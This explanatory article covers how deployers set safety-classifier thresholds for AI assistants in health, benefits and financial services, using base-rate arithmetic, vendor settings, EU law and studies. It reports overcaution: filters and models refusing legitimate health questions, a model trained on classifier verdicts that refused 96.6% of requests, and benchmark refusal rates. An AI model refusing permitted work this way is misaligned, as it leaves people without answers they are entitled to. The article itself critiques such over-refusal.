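# Setting Safety Classifier Thresholds Where a False Alarm Blocks Access to Health, Benefits or Financial Services

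## Scores, thresholds and the case for the strictest setting

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a user's message or an AI assistant's reply is to be harmful. Hospitals, insurers, banks and benefit offices that offer AI assistants to the public can use one classifier to check incoming messages and another to check the assistant's replies. When a score reaches a chosen threshold, the system acts, usually by refusing. A lower threshold is stricter because weaker evidence of harm is enough to trigger a refusal.

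A strict setting lets less harm through but also blocks more people with legitimate questions, who in these services may be asking about a dose, a stopped payment or a frozen account. Whether the strictest setting is also the safest depends on how much extra harm it catches, how many people it wrongly blocks, how serious each kind of error is and whom it affects.

### One message, from question to answer

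Suppose a man tells his health insurer's AI assistant that he has taken his evening tablets twice by mistake, and asks how many would be dangerous. An input classifier scores his message in several categories, including self-harm, before it reaches the language model. If every score is below its threshold, the model writes a reply, which an output classifier then scores. If the reply passes too, the man sees it. A score at or above its threshold from either classifier is a flag.

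Filters can stop an assistant at more points when it uses tools. Microsoft offers four checkpoints for agents on its Azure cloud: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. If a benefits assistant fetches a claimant's file, the file's contents could therefore trip a filter, whatever the claimant typed.

What happens after a flag is a separate choice from the threshold. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes two options for the deployer, which can block the text and show its own message or only record the detection. A fallback instead sends the flagged request to a weaker or more restricted model. OpenAI leaves less of this choice to the deployer. It sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds that it sets, and its responses range from delaying a reply while it runs further checks, to returning an error, to cutting off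 an individual user or a whole organisation.

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, though deployers often see only a coarse version of it. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes one score for the probability that a text is harmful and another for the severity of the harm, each divided into four levels from negligible to high. Even a score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability. A post in the thread *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, points out that the scores from OpenAI's moderation service express the model's confidence and that users should not read them as probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that 10% of the messages scored 0.10 are harmful.

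### Counting the errors

An imaginary assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, is therefore 10%. This figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 (false blocks) | 855 | 900 |
| All messages | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

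A miss is a harmful message that scores below the threshold. A false block is a legitimate message that the system refuses because the classifier flagged it. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the classifier.

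The last two are easy to confuse. A vendor who reports a 5% false positive rate and a deployer who finds that 36% of flags are wrong can be describing the same 45 wrongly flagged people.

At a lower threshold, the classifier might flag 90 of the harmful messages and 180 of the legitimate ones, raising recall to 90% and the false positive rate to 20%. Each such pair of rates is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve through the points for every possible threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the system flags everything. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it never reduces either rate.

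The shape of the curve depends on the classifier and the messages it receives. A good classifier's curve rises steeply before bending to the right, while random guessing produces a diagonal line. Moving the threshold changes the deployer's position on the curve but not the curve itself. Reducing misses and false blocks at the same time requires a better classifier or different information for it to use.

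Published tests often summarize an operating point with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.71 for the table above). This score does not separately weight the harm from a miss or a false block. In older guidance, Google told developers to evaluate classifiers with such measures and then adjust the threshold, and warned that over-filtering can itself cause unintended harm.

### Blocks, refusals and decisions about a person

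The man with the tablets may get an apology instead of an answer even if no classifier flagged his request, because language models learn in training to decline some requests. An exercise in Microsoft's *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* has students ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, and notes that the model may "self-censor" without the filter blocking anything. Over-refusal means turning down a legitimate request, whether the model or one of its filters does it.

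A filter block and a refusal by the model can look identical to the user, especially where the application covers a block with a canned apology. Deployers can usually distinguish them in the logs. On Azure, according to Microsoft, a filter block produces either an error with a content-filter code or a reply that lists a content filter as the reason it ended. Google Cloud records a safety code when its configurable filter stops a response, and a normal stop when the model finishes by itself, as it does after a polite refusal. A deployer who has not checked this may loosen a threshold and see no change, because the refusals came from the model.

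Training a model on a safety classifier's verdicts can also make it refuse more often. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a family of open safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a small language model with the classifier's verdict as its only reward. With its reasoning mode off, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing almost everything was the easy way to earn the reward. Many of those refusals were appropriate, since most of the test prompts were harmful. But a second version, whose reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, scored 98.1% for safety on one outside measure while refusing only 5.3% of the time.

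Fraud and eligibility systems judge a person's claim, account or history and can stop a payment for months, whereas a safety classifier judges a piece of text, and the writer can usually send another. This difference is less clear when flags accumulate against a user. After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI can block the identifier that an application has assigned to that user, and it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI now applies this to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and some questions a health service receives are close to those subjects.

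### How the setting reaches a deployer

Few deployers see the whole curve. Most see a menu of three or four settings, and what the settings measure varies by vendor.

Azure AI Content Safety, which supplies the filters for models on Microsoft's cloud, rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default setting filters medium- and high-severity text in both prompts and replies. The strictest setting also filters low-severity text. Any customer can move between the levels, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off.

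Microsoft's "low" severity level for self-harm covers personal experiences, "including seeking professional help", and its sample message comes from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Low-severity sexual content includes medical prescriptions and diagnosis. A classifier that flagged such messages at the strictest setting would be working as designed, but for a clinic each one would be a false block. The count of errors therefore depends on whose definition of harm applies. A stricter setting on a severity scale also means acting on milder harm, whether the evidence for it is weak or strong.

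Amazon Bedrock Guardrails grades confidence instead. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that at HIGH strength the filter removes anything the classifier rates harmful with low, medium or high confidence, while at LOW strength it removes only what the classifier rates harmful with high confidence. The defaults are less clear. Deployers have to create the guardrail, and AWS's template for automated set-up requires them to specify the strength for prompts. For the web console, *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from the cloud-governance software seller Turbot, gives MEDIUM as the default for the five categories of harmful content and HIGH for attempts to subvert the assistant's instructions.

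For the Gemini API, Google's *Safety settings* lists block levels by probability of harm. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models safe enough without them, though some protections, such as those for child safety, always stay on. In 2024, the default was still to block medium and high probabilities. Google Cloud also lists "off" as the default for current models, but one passage of its instructions still marks medium as the default. Google Cloud's API considers both probability and severity by default, while its web console uses only probability.

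Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The developers trained some classifiers to favour "safe" and others to favour "unsafe", then labelled a text controversial when the classifiers disagreed. In the Qwen Team's tests on public benchmarks, the largest version scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompt set. On OpenAI's moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as harmful, and neither mode was more accurate in general.

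| Product | What the level grades | Strictest setting | Loosest setting that still blocks | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity | Filter low, medium and high | Filter high only | Filter medium and high |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | HIGH | LOW | MEDIUM in the console for most categories, according to Turbot |
| Gemini API | Probability | Block low and above | Block only high | Off |
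| Qwen3Guard | Three labels | Strict | Loose | Deployer chooses |

"High" is the strictest choice on Bedrock and the most permissive active one on Gemini. On Azure it has meant both. Microsoft describes the low setting as flagging content "at low severity and above", which makes it the strictest, but also labels it the least restrictive. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, reported spending four hours with Azure support over content that the service kept blocking. Support had recommended "high", believing it would let more through, but it blocked more, and "low" let the content pass. In Microsoft's programming tools for Windows, by contrast, "low" is the strict end. The safe course is to send a few test messages of known severity and see which setting blocks more.

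### Which services count as essential

European law has a working definition of the services where a wrongful refusal matters most. The EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and point 5 of Annex III, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces it, concerns access to "essential private services and essential public services and benefits". It covers four uses:

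- (a) judging, by or for a public authority, whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits and services, healthcare included, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
- (b) evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect financial fraud;
- (c) assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
- (d) classifying emergency calls, dispatching or prioritising emergency services, and triaging emergency patients.

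*Recital 58*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes essential services as those people need "to fully participate in society or to improve one's standard of living". It names healthcare, social security, social services, and housing and social assistance as public examples. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists housing, electricity, water, telecommunications, transport, bank accounts and mortgages as essential private services, but excludes stock trading and premium credit cards.

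An assistant's safety filter is ordinarily not one of the systems in point 5. It scores text for harm and does not decide eligibility, credit, premiums or the order in which ambulances are sent. The worked examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* do not include a content filter, but the most similar ones support this reading. For instance, a tool that helps people fill in a credit application is out of scope. A filter could fall under point 5 if its output were also used for another purpose. The Commission counts a chatbot that triages contacts with emergency mental health services as high-risk, so a self-harm score that decided how soon a crisis worker replied would probably fall under (d). It also counts systems that mark benefit applications for fraud checks, because the mark can delay or suspend a payment. A message filter would be close to such a system if its flags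 were added to the claimant's file for use in deciding the claim.

These readings are provisional. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties on Annex III systems, including monitoring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* adds that those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

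### The argument for the strictest setting

Someone who runs one of these assistants and must answer for its failures can make a respectable case for turning every filter to its strictest setting. This fits vendors' advice, such as Microsoft's guidance to deployers to "Start restrictive, then relax". The case has six premises.

1. Most flags are right. Developers train these classifiers on large collections of labelled examples, and the good ones score well on public tests. When such a classifier flags a message, the likeliest explanation is that something is wrong with the message.

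2. A stricter setting catches appreciably more harm. People with bad intentions phrase things carefully, and people in danger hint, so some of the messages that matter most will get middling scores. AWS tells its customers that as filter strength rises, the probability of seeing harmful content in their application falls.

3. A wrongly blocked person loses little. The assistant is one channel among several. The person can reword the question, telephone, or ask a pharmacist or an adviser, and the error message in Google's own example invites the user to "modify your input and retry".

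4. A miss is so much worse than a false block that the exchange is worthwhile. An assistant that gives a lethal dose to someone in despair, or coaches a fraudster through a pensioner's account, may do damage that nobody can undo. Many small inconveniences are a fair price for preventing one such case.

5. Errors fall evenly on people. Everyone meets the same threshold, and the classifier receives text, with no field for the writer's race, age or income. All users therefore share the inconvenience of strictness, and no group has a special complaint.

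6. Nothing better than a default is available. A benefits office has no labelled sample of its own traffic and no staff to build one, while the vendor has tested its levels on far more data. Outside auditors push in the same direction: Trend Micro, a security firm, rates a Bedrock filter set below MEDIUM as a high and unacceptable risk. An office that has to pick from a short menu, with no evidence of its own for choosing between the entries, should pick the most protective.

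## Base rates: why most flags can be false

Whether most flags are right depends on how common harmful messages are, as well as on how accurate the classifier is. The first premise in the case for the strictest setting, that most flags are right, is based on test scores. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for reviewing conversations at scale, reports that many models now exceed 95% F1 on several public benchmarks, so the benchmarks barely separate one strong classifier from another. But harmful messages are much more common in test sets than on most live services, so high scores don't establish that most flags on a live service are right.

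### From recall to precision

Take N messages, a share b of them harmful. A classifier with recall r flags rbN of the harmful ones. The other (1 − b)N messages are legitimate, and with a false positive rate of f the classifier flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is the flag.

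Suppose a health service's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.05% are harmful. The assistant uses a classifier at a strict setting, with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and refuses every message the classifier flags.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 475 | 25 (misses) | 500 |
| Legitimate | 19,990 (false blocks) | 979,510 | 999,500 |
| All messages | 20,465 | 979,535 | 1,000,000 |

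Precision is 475 out of 20,465, or 2.3%. For every harmful message it stops, the assistant turns away 42 legitimate ones.

On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the classifier in this example would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 96%, which would place it among the strong models on the public benchmarks, but on the million messages its F1 is 4.5%.

Before the classifier runs, the odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 1,999. The classifier flags 95% of harmful messages and 2% of legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5, to about 1 to 42. The odds remain low after this large increase because harmful messages are so rare. On the half-harmful test set, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the same flag raises them to 47.5 to 1.

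Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even when most flags are false. The strict setting is 98.0% accurate on the million messages, but a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) likewise notes that a model can reach 99% accuracy while detecting no rare events, and that only precision reveals an excess of false alarms.

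Rearranging the formula shows that most flags are right when the base rate is above f / (r + f), which is 2.1% here. Below that, better recall hardly helps. At a base rate of 0.05%, catching every harmful message would raise precision only from 2.3% to 2.4%. To make half the flags right at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from one legitimate message in 50 to about one in 2,100.

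### How rare harmful messages are

The 0.05% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that this share of ChatGPT messages contains explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. It also estimates that, in any one week, about 0.15% of active users write something that explicitly suggests they may be planning or intending suicide. This second figure counts people rather than messages and excludes implicit indicators. A filter scores messages, so the per-message figure belongs in the formula.

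"Harmful" here means whatever the classifier is meant to detect. People who write about ending their lives ask for help more often than for a method, and refusing may be the wrong response even when the flag is correct.

OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. Small differences in measurement matter when events are this rare. A detector that wrongly marked one message in 5,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.02%. The figures also come from ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. A benefits office might see fewer such messages and a crisis charity far more, so a deployer has to estimate its own rate.

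Most flags would still be false even if the base rate were considerably higher. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Adding both to the suicide figure, and ignoring any overlap, gives a base rate of 0.09% and a precision of 4.1%. If the true base rate were 0.5%, ten times the original figure, precision would be 19%, and about four in five flags would still be false.

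OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### A crisis filter at realistic rates

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to a real product, Verily's filter for detecting mental health crises in text. Verily, a health-technology company, funded the study and employs most of its authors.

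The study used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half were crises, with 100 messages in each of nine categories, including suicide, psychosis, abuse and substance misuse. The other half were ordinary health-service business: appointments, billing, picking up medication and reading a lab result. Two licensed clinicians labelled every message and agreed almost perfectly. Against their labels, the filter had a recall (reported as sensitivity) of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. Specificity is the share of legitimate messages that a classifier does not flag, so the false positive rate was 0.8%. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crises and flagged 7 of the 900 ordinary messages.

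The second test used 794 human-written messages from a public Nvidia safety dataset, after two clinicians had corrected about 7% of the labels. Half of the messages were again crises. Recall stayed high at 98.2%, but the false positive rate rose to 14.1%.

The difference probably comes from the legitimate messages. A question about a billing code is easy to tell apart from a suicide note, and 91% of the crisis messages in the simulated set were explicit. The Nvidia messages came from a subset about suicide and self-harm, where safe messages are likely to resemble unsafe ones much more closely. A health service receives both routine questions and safe messages about suicide or self-harm.

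Because crises made up half of each test set, the study also projected precision at lower crisis rates. It did the same for OpenAI's moderation model, a general-purpose classifier. The last column below applies the formula to the study's recall and specificity at the running example's base rate.

| Classifier and messages | 50% (the test itself) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
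| Verily filter, simulated | 99.2% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 38.3% | 5.8% |
| Verily filter, Nvidia | 87.5% | 26.8% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI moderation, simulated | 99.7% | 95.7% | 80.9% | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| OpenAI moderation, Nvidia | 89.8% | 31.5% | 8.1% | 4.2% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's model looks best on the simulated messages because it raised only one false alarm in 900, but it also missed 58% of the crises. Its 67.8% estimate is uncertain because it rests on that one false alarm, and the 95% interval runs from 30% to 95%.

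Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best models will produce many false alarms where crises are rare, so fully autonomous use would burden people who are not in crisis. They recommend their filter as a screening tool, with a human checking the alerts.

### Precision on live traffic

Projections assume that a classifier's error rates on the test set will hold in use, but few published studies check this on real users. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. It covers Ash, a mental health assistant made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any classifier's output and found suicide or self-harm risk in six of them (1.0%).

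The team used a language model as an automated reviewer. It flagged all six real cases, for a measured recall of 100%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, a false positive rate of 0.8%. So 6 of its 11 flags were correct, a precision of 54.5%, even though risk is about as common on this service as on any. With only six real cases, true recall could be as low as 54%.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) presents a family of small Polish-language safety classifiers, with a threshold that its developers recalibrated to favour precision over recall. *Baszta* (2026), a later paper on a rival classifier, relays the results on real user traffic and puts harmful input at a few percent of messages. Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of messages, and 77.7% of those flags were correct. Precision was 11.4% for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard and 31.6% for a third classifier, so most of their flags were false.

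Most flags were therefore false for one of these three classifiers on that traffic. Getting mostly correct flags took a base rate some tens of times higher than OpenAI's figure and a calculated false positive rate under 1%. Some of Qwen3Guard's errors may be disagreements about definitions, since it covers categories such as privacy that the Polish scheme leaves out.

*Baszta* also explains why the classifiers rank differently in its tests. One test set is 43.7% harmful, and the other is entirely harmful, so it contains no legitimate messages that could be falsely flagged. A classifier that flags very freely therefore does well on both sets but has low precision on live traffic. The paper concludes that neither ranking can substitute for the other.

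### Many messages and several filters

A false positive rate applies to each message, so a person's chance of being falsely blocked at least once grows with the number of messages they send. If each legitimate message has a 1% chance of being flagged and the errors are independent, a person who sends 20 legitimate messages has an 18% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.99^20). At the running example's 2% rate, the chance is 33%.

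Twenty messages is a plausible length for a conversation about something difficult. In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), licensed psychologists played patients in chats with an AI therapist, and the chats averaged 16.9 user messages. The team, mostly from the digital health company Sword Health, trained specialist classifiers for such conversations and compared them with general-purpose ones. At 95% recall, their best model wrongly flagged 5.4% of safe messages. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose classifier from Meta, wrongly flagged 8.8%. If a conversation had 17 safe messages and errors were independent, those rates would produce at least one false flag in 61% and 79% of conversations, respectively.

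False flags accumulate across a user's messages, which matters even more when a service acts on the person instead of the message. If each user sends 20 messages a week under the strict setting, about a third of those with nothing harmful to say would be flagged at least once. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even if the classifier caught all of them, they would make up only about one in 220 flagged users.

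The assumption that errors are independent is weak. Errors tend to repeat because a person's subject and vocabulary carry over from one message to the next. A man who takes an opioid for pain, for example, may name the drug in most of his messages. Some classifiers, including MindGuard, also include the earlier conversation when scoring each new message, so a phrase that caused one false flag can cause another.

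Harmful messages cluster in Farinhas and colleagues' data. They made up 3.7% of messages, and 25.4% of conversations contained at least one. If they had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in nearly half the conversations. Part of this clustering comes from the study's design, because the psychologists had instructions to play both low-risk and high-risk patients.

When false blocks are concentrated among certain users, fewer people ever meet one, but those who do bear a greater burden. For example, the average false positive rate could be 1%, with one user in ten at 5.5% and everyone else at 0.5%. Over 20 messages, 15% of all users would meet at least one false block, compared with 18% if everyone had the same 1% rate. The share would be 68% among the tenth with the higher rate and 10% among the rest. In the extreme case, the average is still 1%, but 1% of users are blocked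 on every message and cannot use the service at all, while the other 99% are never falsely blocked.

Adding filters increases false blocks, much as adding messages does, if any one filter can block. An agent with the four checkpoints that Microsoft offers, each with an independent 1% false positive rate, would wrongly stop 3.9% of legitimate exchanges. Over 20 exchanges, the chance of at least one false block reaches 55%. Filters that make the same mistakes add fewer false blocks, but they also catch less that the other filters miss.

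Requiring filters to agree has the opposite effect. A second classifier with the same recall and false positive rate could check the strict setting's flags, with the system blocking only when both flagged. If their errors were independent, 451 true flags and 400 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 2.3% to 53%, but there would be 24 more misses. Real classifiers learn from similar data and make errors on similar phrases, so the gain would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

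Ash's live safety system uses a fast model designed for high recall and a slower language model that checks its flags. The audit of Ash also shows how much the rule for combining verdicts can change the number of flags. Stamatis and colleagues ran their automated reviewer four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. It flagged 576 of them at least once but only 258 at least three times. Clinicians read the 276 conversations that the reviewer had flagged and Ash's own classifier had not, and found no suicide or self-harm risk in 231 of them.

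That was more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so for the December batch the team required three flags out of four. Clinicians then reviewed 68 conversations and confirmed risk in 35. The stricter rule would still have caught the three serious failures in the September batch, in which a person at risk had received no crisis resources, because the reviewer had raised at least three flags in each conversation.

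### What medicine makes of low precision

Psychiatrists have argued about this arithmetic for decades. In a 1983 study, Alex Pokorny found that 96.3% of high-risk predictions of suicide were false positives, and that more than half of the suicides occurred among people rated low-risk (revisited in Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017, *Pokorny's complaint*).

More data and better statistics did not remove the problem. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), a systematic review by Belsher and colleagues, covered 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models had an accuracy of 80% or better, but for deaths by suicide, most had a precision of 1% or less. Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

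These models forecast an event from a patient's records, which is harder than recognising what a message already contains, so their precision can't be used to estimate a safety classifier's. The base rate has the same effect on both, however, and Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) show it in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, using a hypothetical algorithm whose flag multiplies the odds of the event by ten. That is slightly better than the pooled results of the 53 studies they reviewed. For suicide in the general population, where the yearly rate is 0.01%, the algorithm's precision is 0.1%. For suicide after a hospital visit for self-harm (2%) it is 17%, and for repeated self-harm in the same patients (16%) it is 66%. They also warn that many studies sample half cases and half controls, which inflates precision in the same way as a test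 set in which half the messages are harmful.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) draw a different conclusion from the same numbers and object to judging a model by its precision at all. They argue that precision changes with the threshold and that the right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. In their view, low precision may not be a problem if being classed as high-risk does a patient no harm and the follow-up is itself beneficial.

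*Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) models a US primary care population in which every flagged patient gets a short extra assessment, costing $76, and then one of two interventions. It counts a scheme as cost-effective if it costs no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained. Follow-up telephone calls, at $96 a patient, met that limit if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. A course of therapy, at $1,088, required at least 1.7%. Several existing models meet both requirements. Spittal and colleagues still consider the algorithms too inaccurate for screening, partly because the algorithms class as low-risk more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die.

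Seyedsalehi and Fazel are right that low precision alone does not make a setting unacceptable. The strict setting misses only 25 harmful messages, and its 2.3% precision would be acceptable if each flag led to a friendly phone call. In the screening schemes, a flag gives the patient an extra assessment or call, so a false alarm mostly wastes the clinic's money. But when a flag makes an assistant refuse, a false alarm denies the person the answer they came for, and the strict setting does this 19,990 times per million messages.

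## What a stricter setting catches and what it blocks

The second premise in the case for the strictest setting is that it catches appreciably more harm than a moderate one. A stricter setting never catches less, but it may catch only slightly more. The total it catches is a poor guide, since a moderate setting would have caught most of the same messages. The relevant comparison is between the extra harm the stricter setting stops and the extra legitimate requests it blocks.

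### Web filters in schools and libraries

One of the clearest measurements comes from a 2002 test of six web-filtering products, of the kind that American schools and libraries used to block pornography. Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and colleagues ran the test and published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. KFF, the health foundation that funded the work, released them as *See No Evil* (2002). Federal law required filters in schools and libraries that took federal funds, but each institution chose its own setting.

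The team searched six major search engines, with no filter in place, for 24 health topics and for pornography, and collected 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. They then checked which sites the products blocked at three settings. *See No Evil*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the full report, describes these settings. The least restrictive covered only pornography. The intermediate one followed the configuration of a statewide school network and added subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material. The most restrictive covered any category that a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating.

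| Share blocked | Least restrictive | Most restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic sites | 87% | 91% |
| All health sites | 1.4% | 24% |
| Sexual-health sites | 9% | 50% |
| "Safe sex" sites blocked by at least one product | 33% | 91% |

The first three rows are averages across the six products. The Associated Press' *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites* reports that at the intermediate setting, the products blocked 5% of all health sites, but 20% of sites about safe sex and 27% of sites about condoms. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that the setting made more difference than the choice of product.

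The most restrictive setting therefore blocked 4 more of every 100 pornographic sites than the least restrictive setting did, and about 23 more of every 100 health sites. The share of these additional blocks that were correct depends on the mix of sites people try to open. If a tenth are pornographic and the rest are health sites, then for every 1,000 sites the most restrictive setting blocks 4 more pornographic sites and about 203 more health sites, so only 1.9% of the additional blocks are correct. The setting's overall precision is much higher, at 30%, only because it includes the 87 pornographic sites that the least restrictive setting also blocks.

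At their most restrictive settings, some internet filters blocked a page of facts about genital herpes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a federal guide to birth control. Kaiser Health News' *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says* reports that only one of the 20 school districts and library systems with filters that researchers polled used the least restrictive setting, which produced the fewest such errors.

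A spokesman for the filter company N2H2 said the study had "laid to rest" the argument that blocking pornography also blocks health information. This was largely fair for the least restrictive setting, except on sexual health. KFF concluded that filters could block pornography without much loss of health information, as long as they weren't set at their most restrictive.

The strictest web filters blocked additional whole subjects, whereas a lower threshold acts on weaker evidence of the same harm. In this respect, the filters are more like Azure's severity levels. They presumably also blocked more gambling and hate sites, and the 1.9% does not include that benefit for schools that wanted those sites blocked. But a school that chose the strictest setting to keep out pornography gained very little.

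### 240 false blocks for each extra catch

The same comparison works for the health service's assistant, which handles 1,000,000 messages, 500 of them harmful. Suppose its classifier also has a moderate setting with 80% recall and a 0.2% false positive rate.

| | Moderate | Strict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 400 | 475 | +75 |
| Misses | 100 | 25 | −75 |
| False blocks | 1,999 | 19,990 | +17,991 |
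| Precision | 16.7% | 2.3% | 0.4% of the additional flags |
| False blocks per harmful message flagged | 5 | 42 | 240 |

The strict setting's average of 42 false blocks per catch is already bad, but it understates the harm of moving there from the moderate setting. The moderate setting makes 400 catches with 5 false blocks for each, while the strict setting adds only 75 more, with 240 false blocks for each additional catch.

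Someone who has to answer for the assistant's failures could reply that misses fall by three quarters, and that 75 harmful messages matter in a health service. They would be right, and in that sense the premise holds in this example. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. A vendor's menu of three or four levels does not show that this setting adds 240 false blocks for each miss it prevents, or that this ratio has changed almost fiftyfold from the previous level.

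The rate worsens because the extra messages that the strict setting flags are less likely to be harmful. The moderate setting flags 80% of harmful messages and 0.2% of legitimate ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a message is harmful by 400. The strict setting also flags messages that score between the two thresholds. That range contains 15% of the harmful messages and 1.8% of the legitimate ones, so a score within it multiplies the odds by only 8.3. Odds of 1 to 1,999 become 1 to 240.

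The 8.3 is also the rise in recall divided by the rise in the false positive rate, which is the slope of the receiver operating characteristic curve between the two settings. The slope falls as the threshold falls, because a good classifier gives its highest scores to the clearest cases, so each further step towards strictness flags cases with weaker evidence.

For a base rate b, a rise in recall of Δr and a rise in the false positive rate of Δf, the number of false blocks per extra catch is:

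(1 − b)/b × Δf/Δr

The first factor depends on the service and the second on the classifier. With the same classifier, the number of extra false alarms for each extra harmful message caught falls from 240 to 24 at a base rate of 0.5%, to 12 at 1%, and to about 1 if a tenth of all messages are harmful. A crisis charity and a benefits office could buy the same product, make the same threshold change and get very different ratios.

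Moving from the moderate to the strict setting lowers F1 on the million messages, but a test set can make the strict setting look clearly better. If half the test messages are harmful, the same move catches eight more harmful messages for each additional false block and raises F1.

### What models refuse in health

Those rates are invented, and vendors seldom publish both error rates for each setting. There is more evidence on refusals by language models themselves. A deployer usually cannot adjust a model's caution with a slider, but the model makes the same two kinds of error.

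To build *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from existing datasets and had a language model with few safety restrictions rewrite them as benign requests that still sounded risky. They kept a rewritten prompt if at least four of seven safety classifiers labeled it harmless. That left 31,920 prompts in seven categories, including self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation. The team tested 30 models on these prompts and sorted the prompts by how many models refused them. The "Hard" set consists of about 1,000 prompts that at least ten models refused.

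| Model | Refused, all Hard prompts | Refused, self-harm prompts | Refusal of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 84.5% | Among the highest |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 77.5% | Among the highest |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 36.6% | Upper middle |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 39.4% | Upper middle |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | 6.9% | 7.0% | Among the lowest |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% | Below GPT, Gemini and Llama models |

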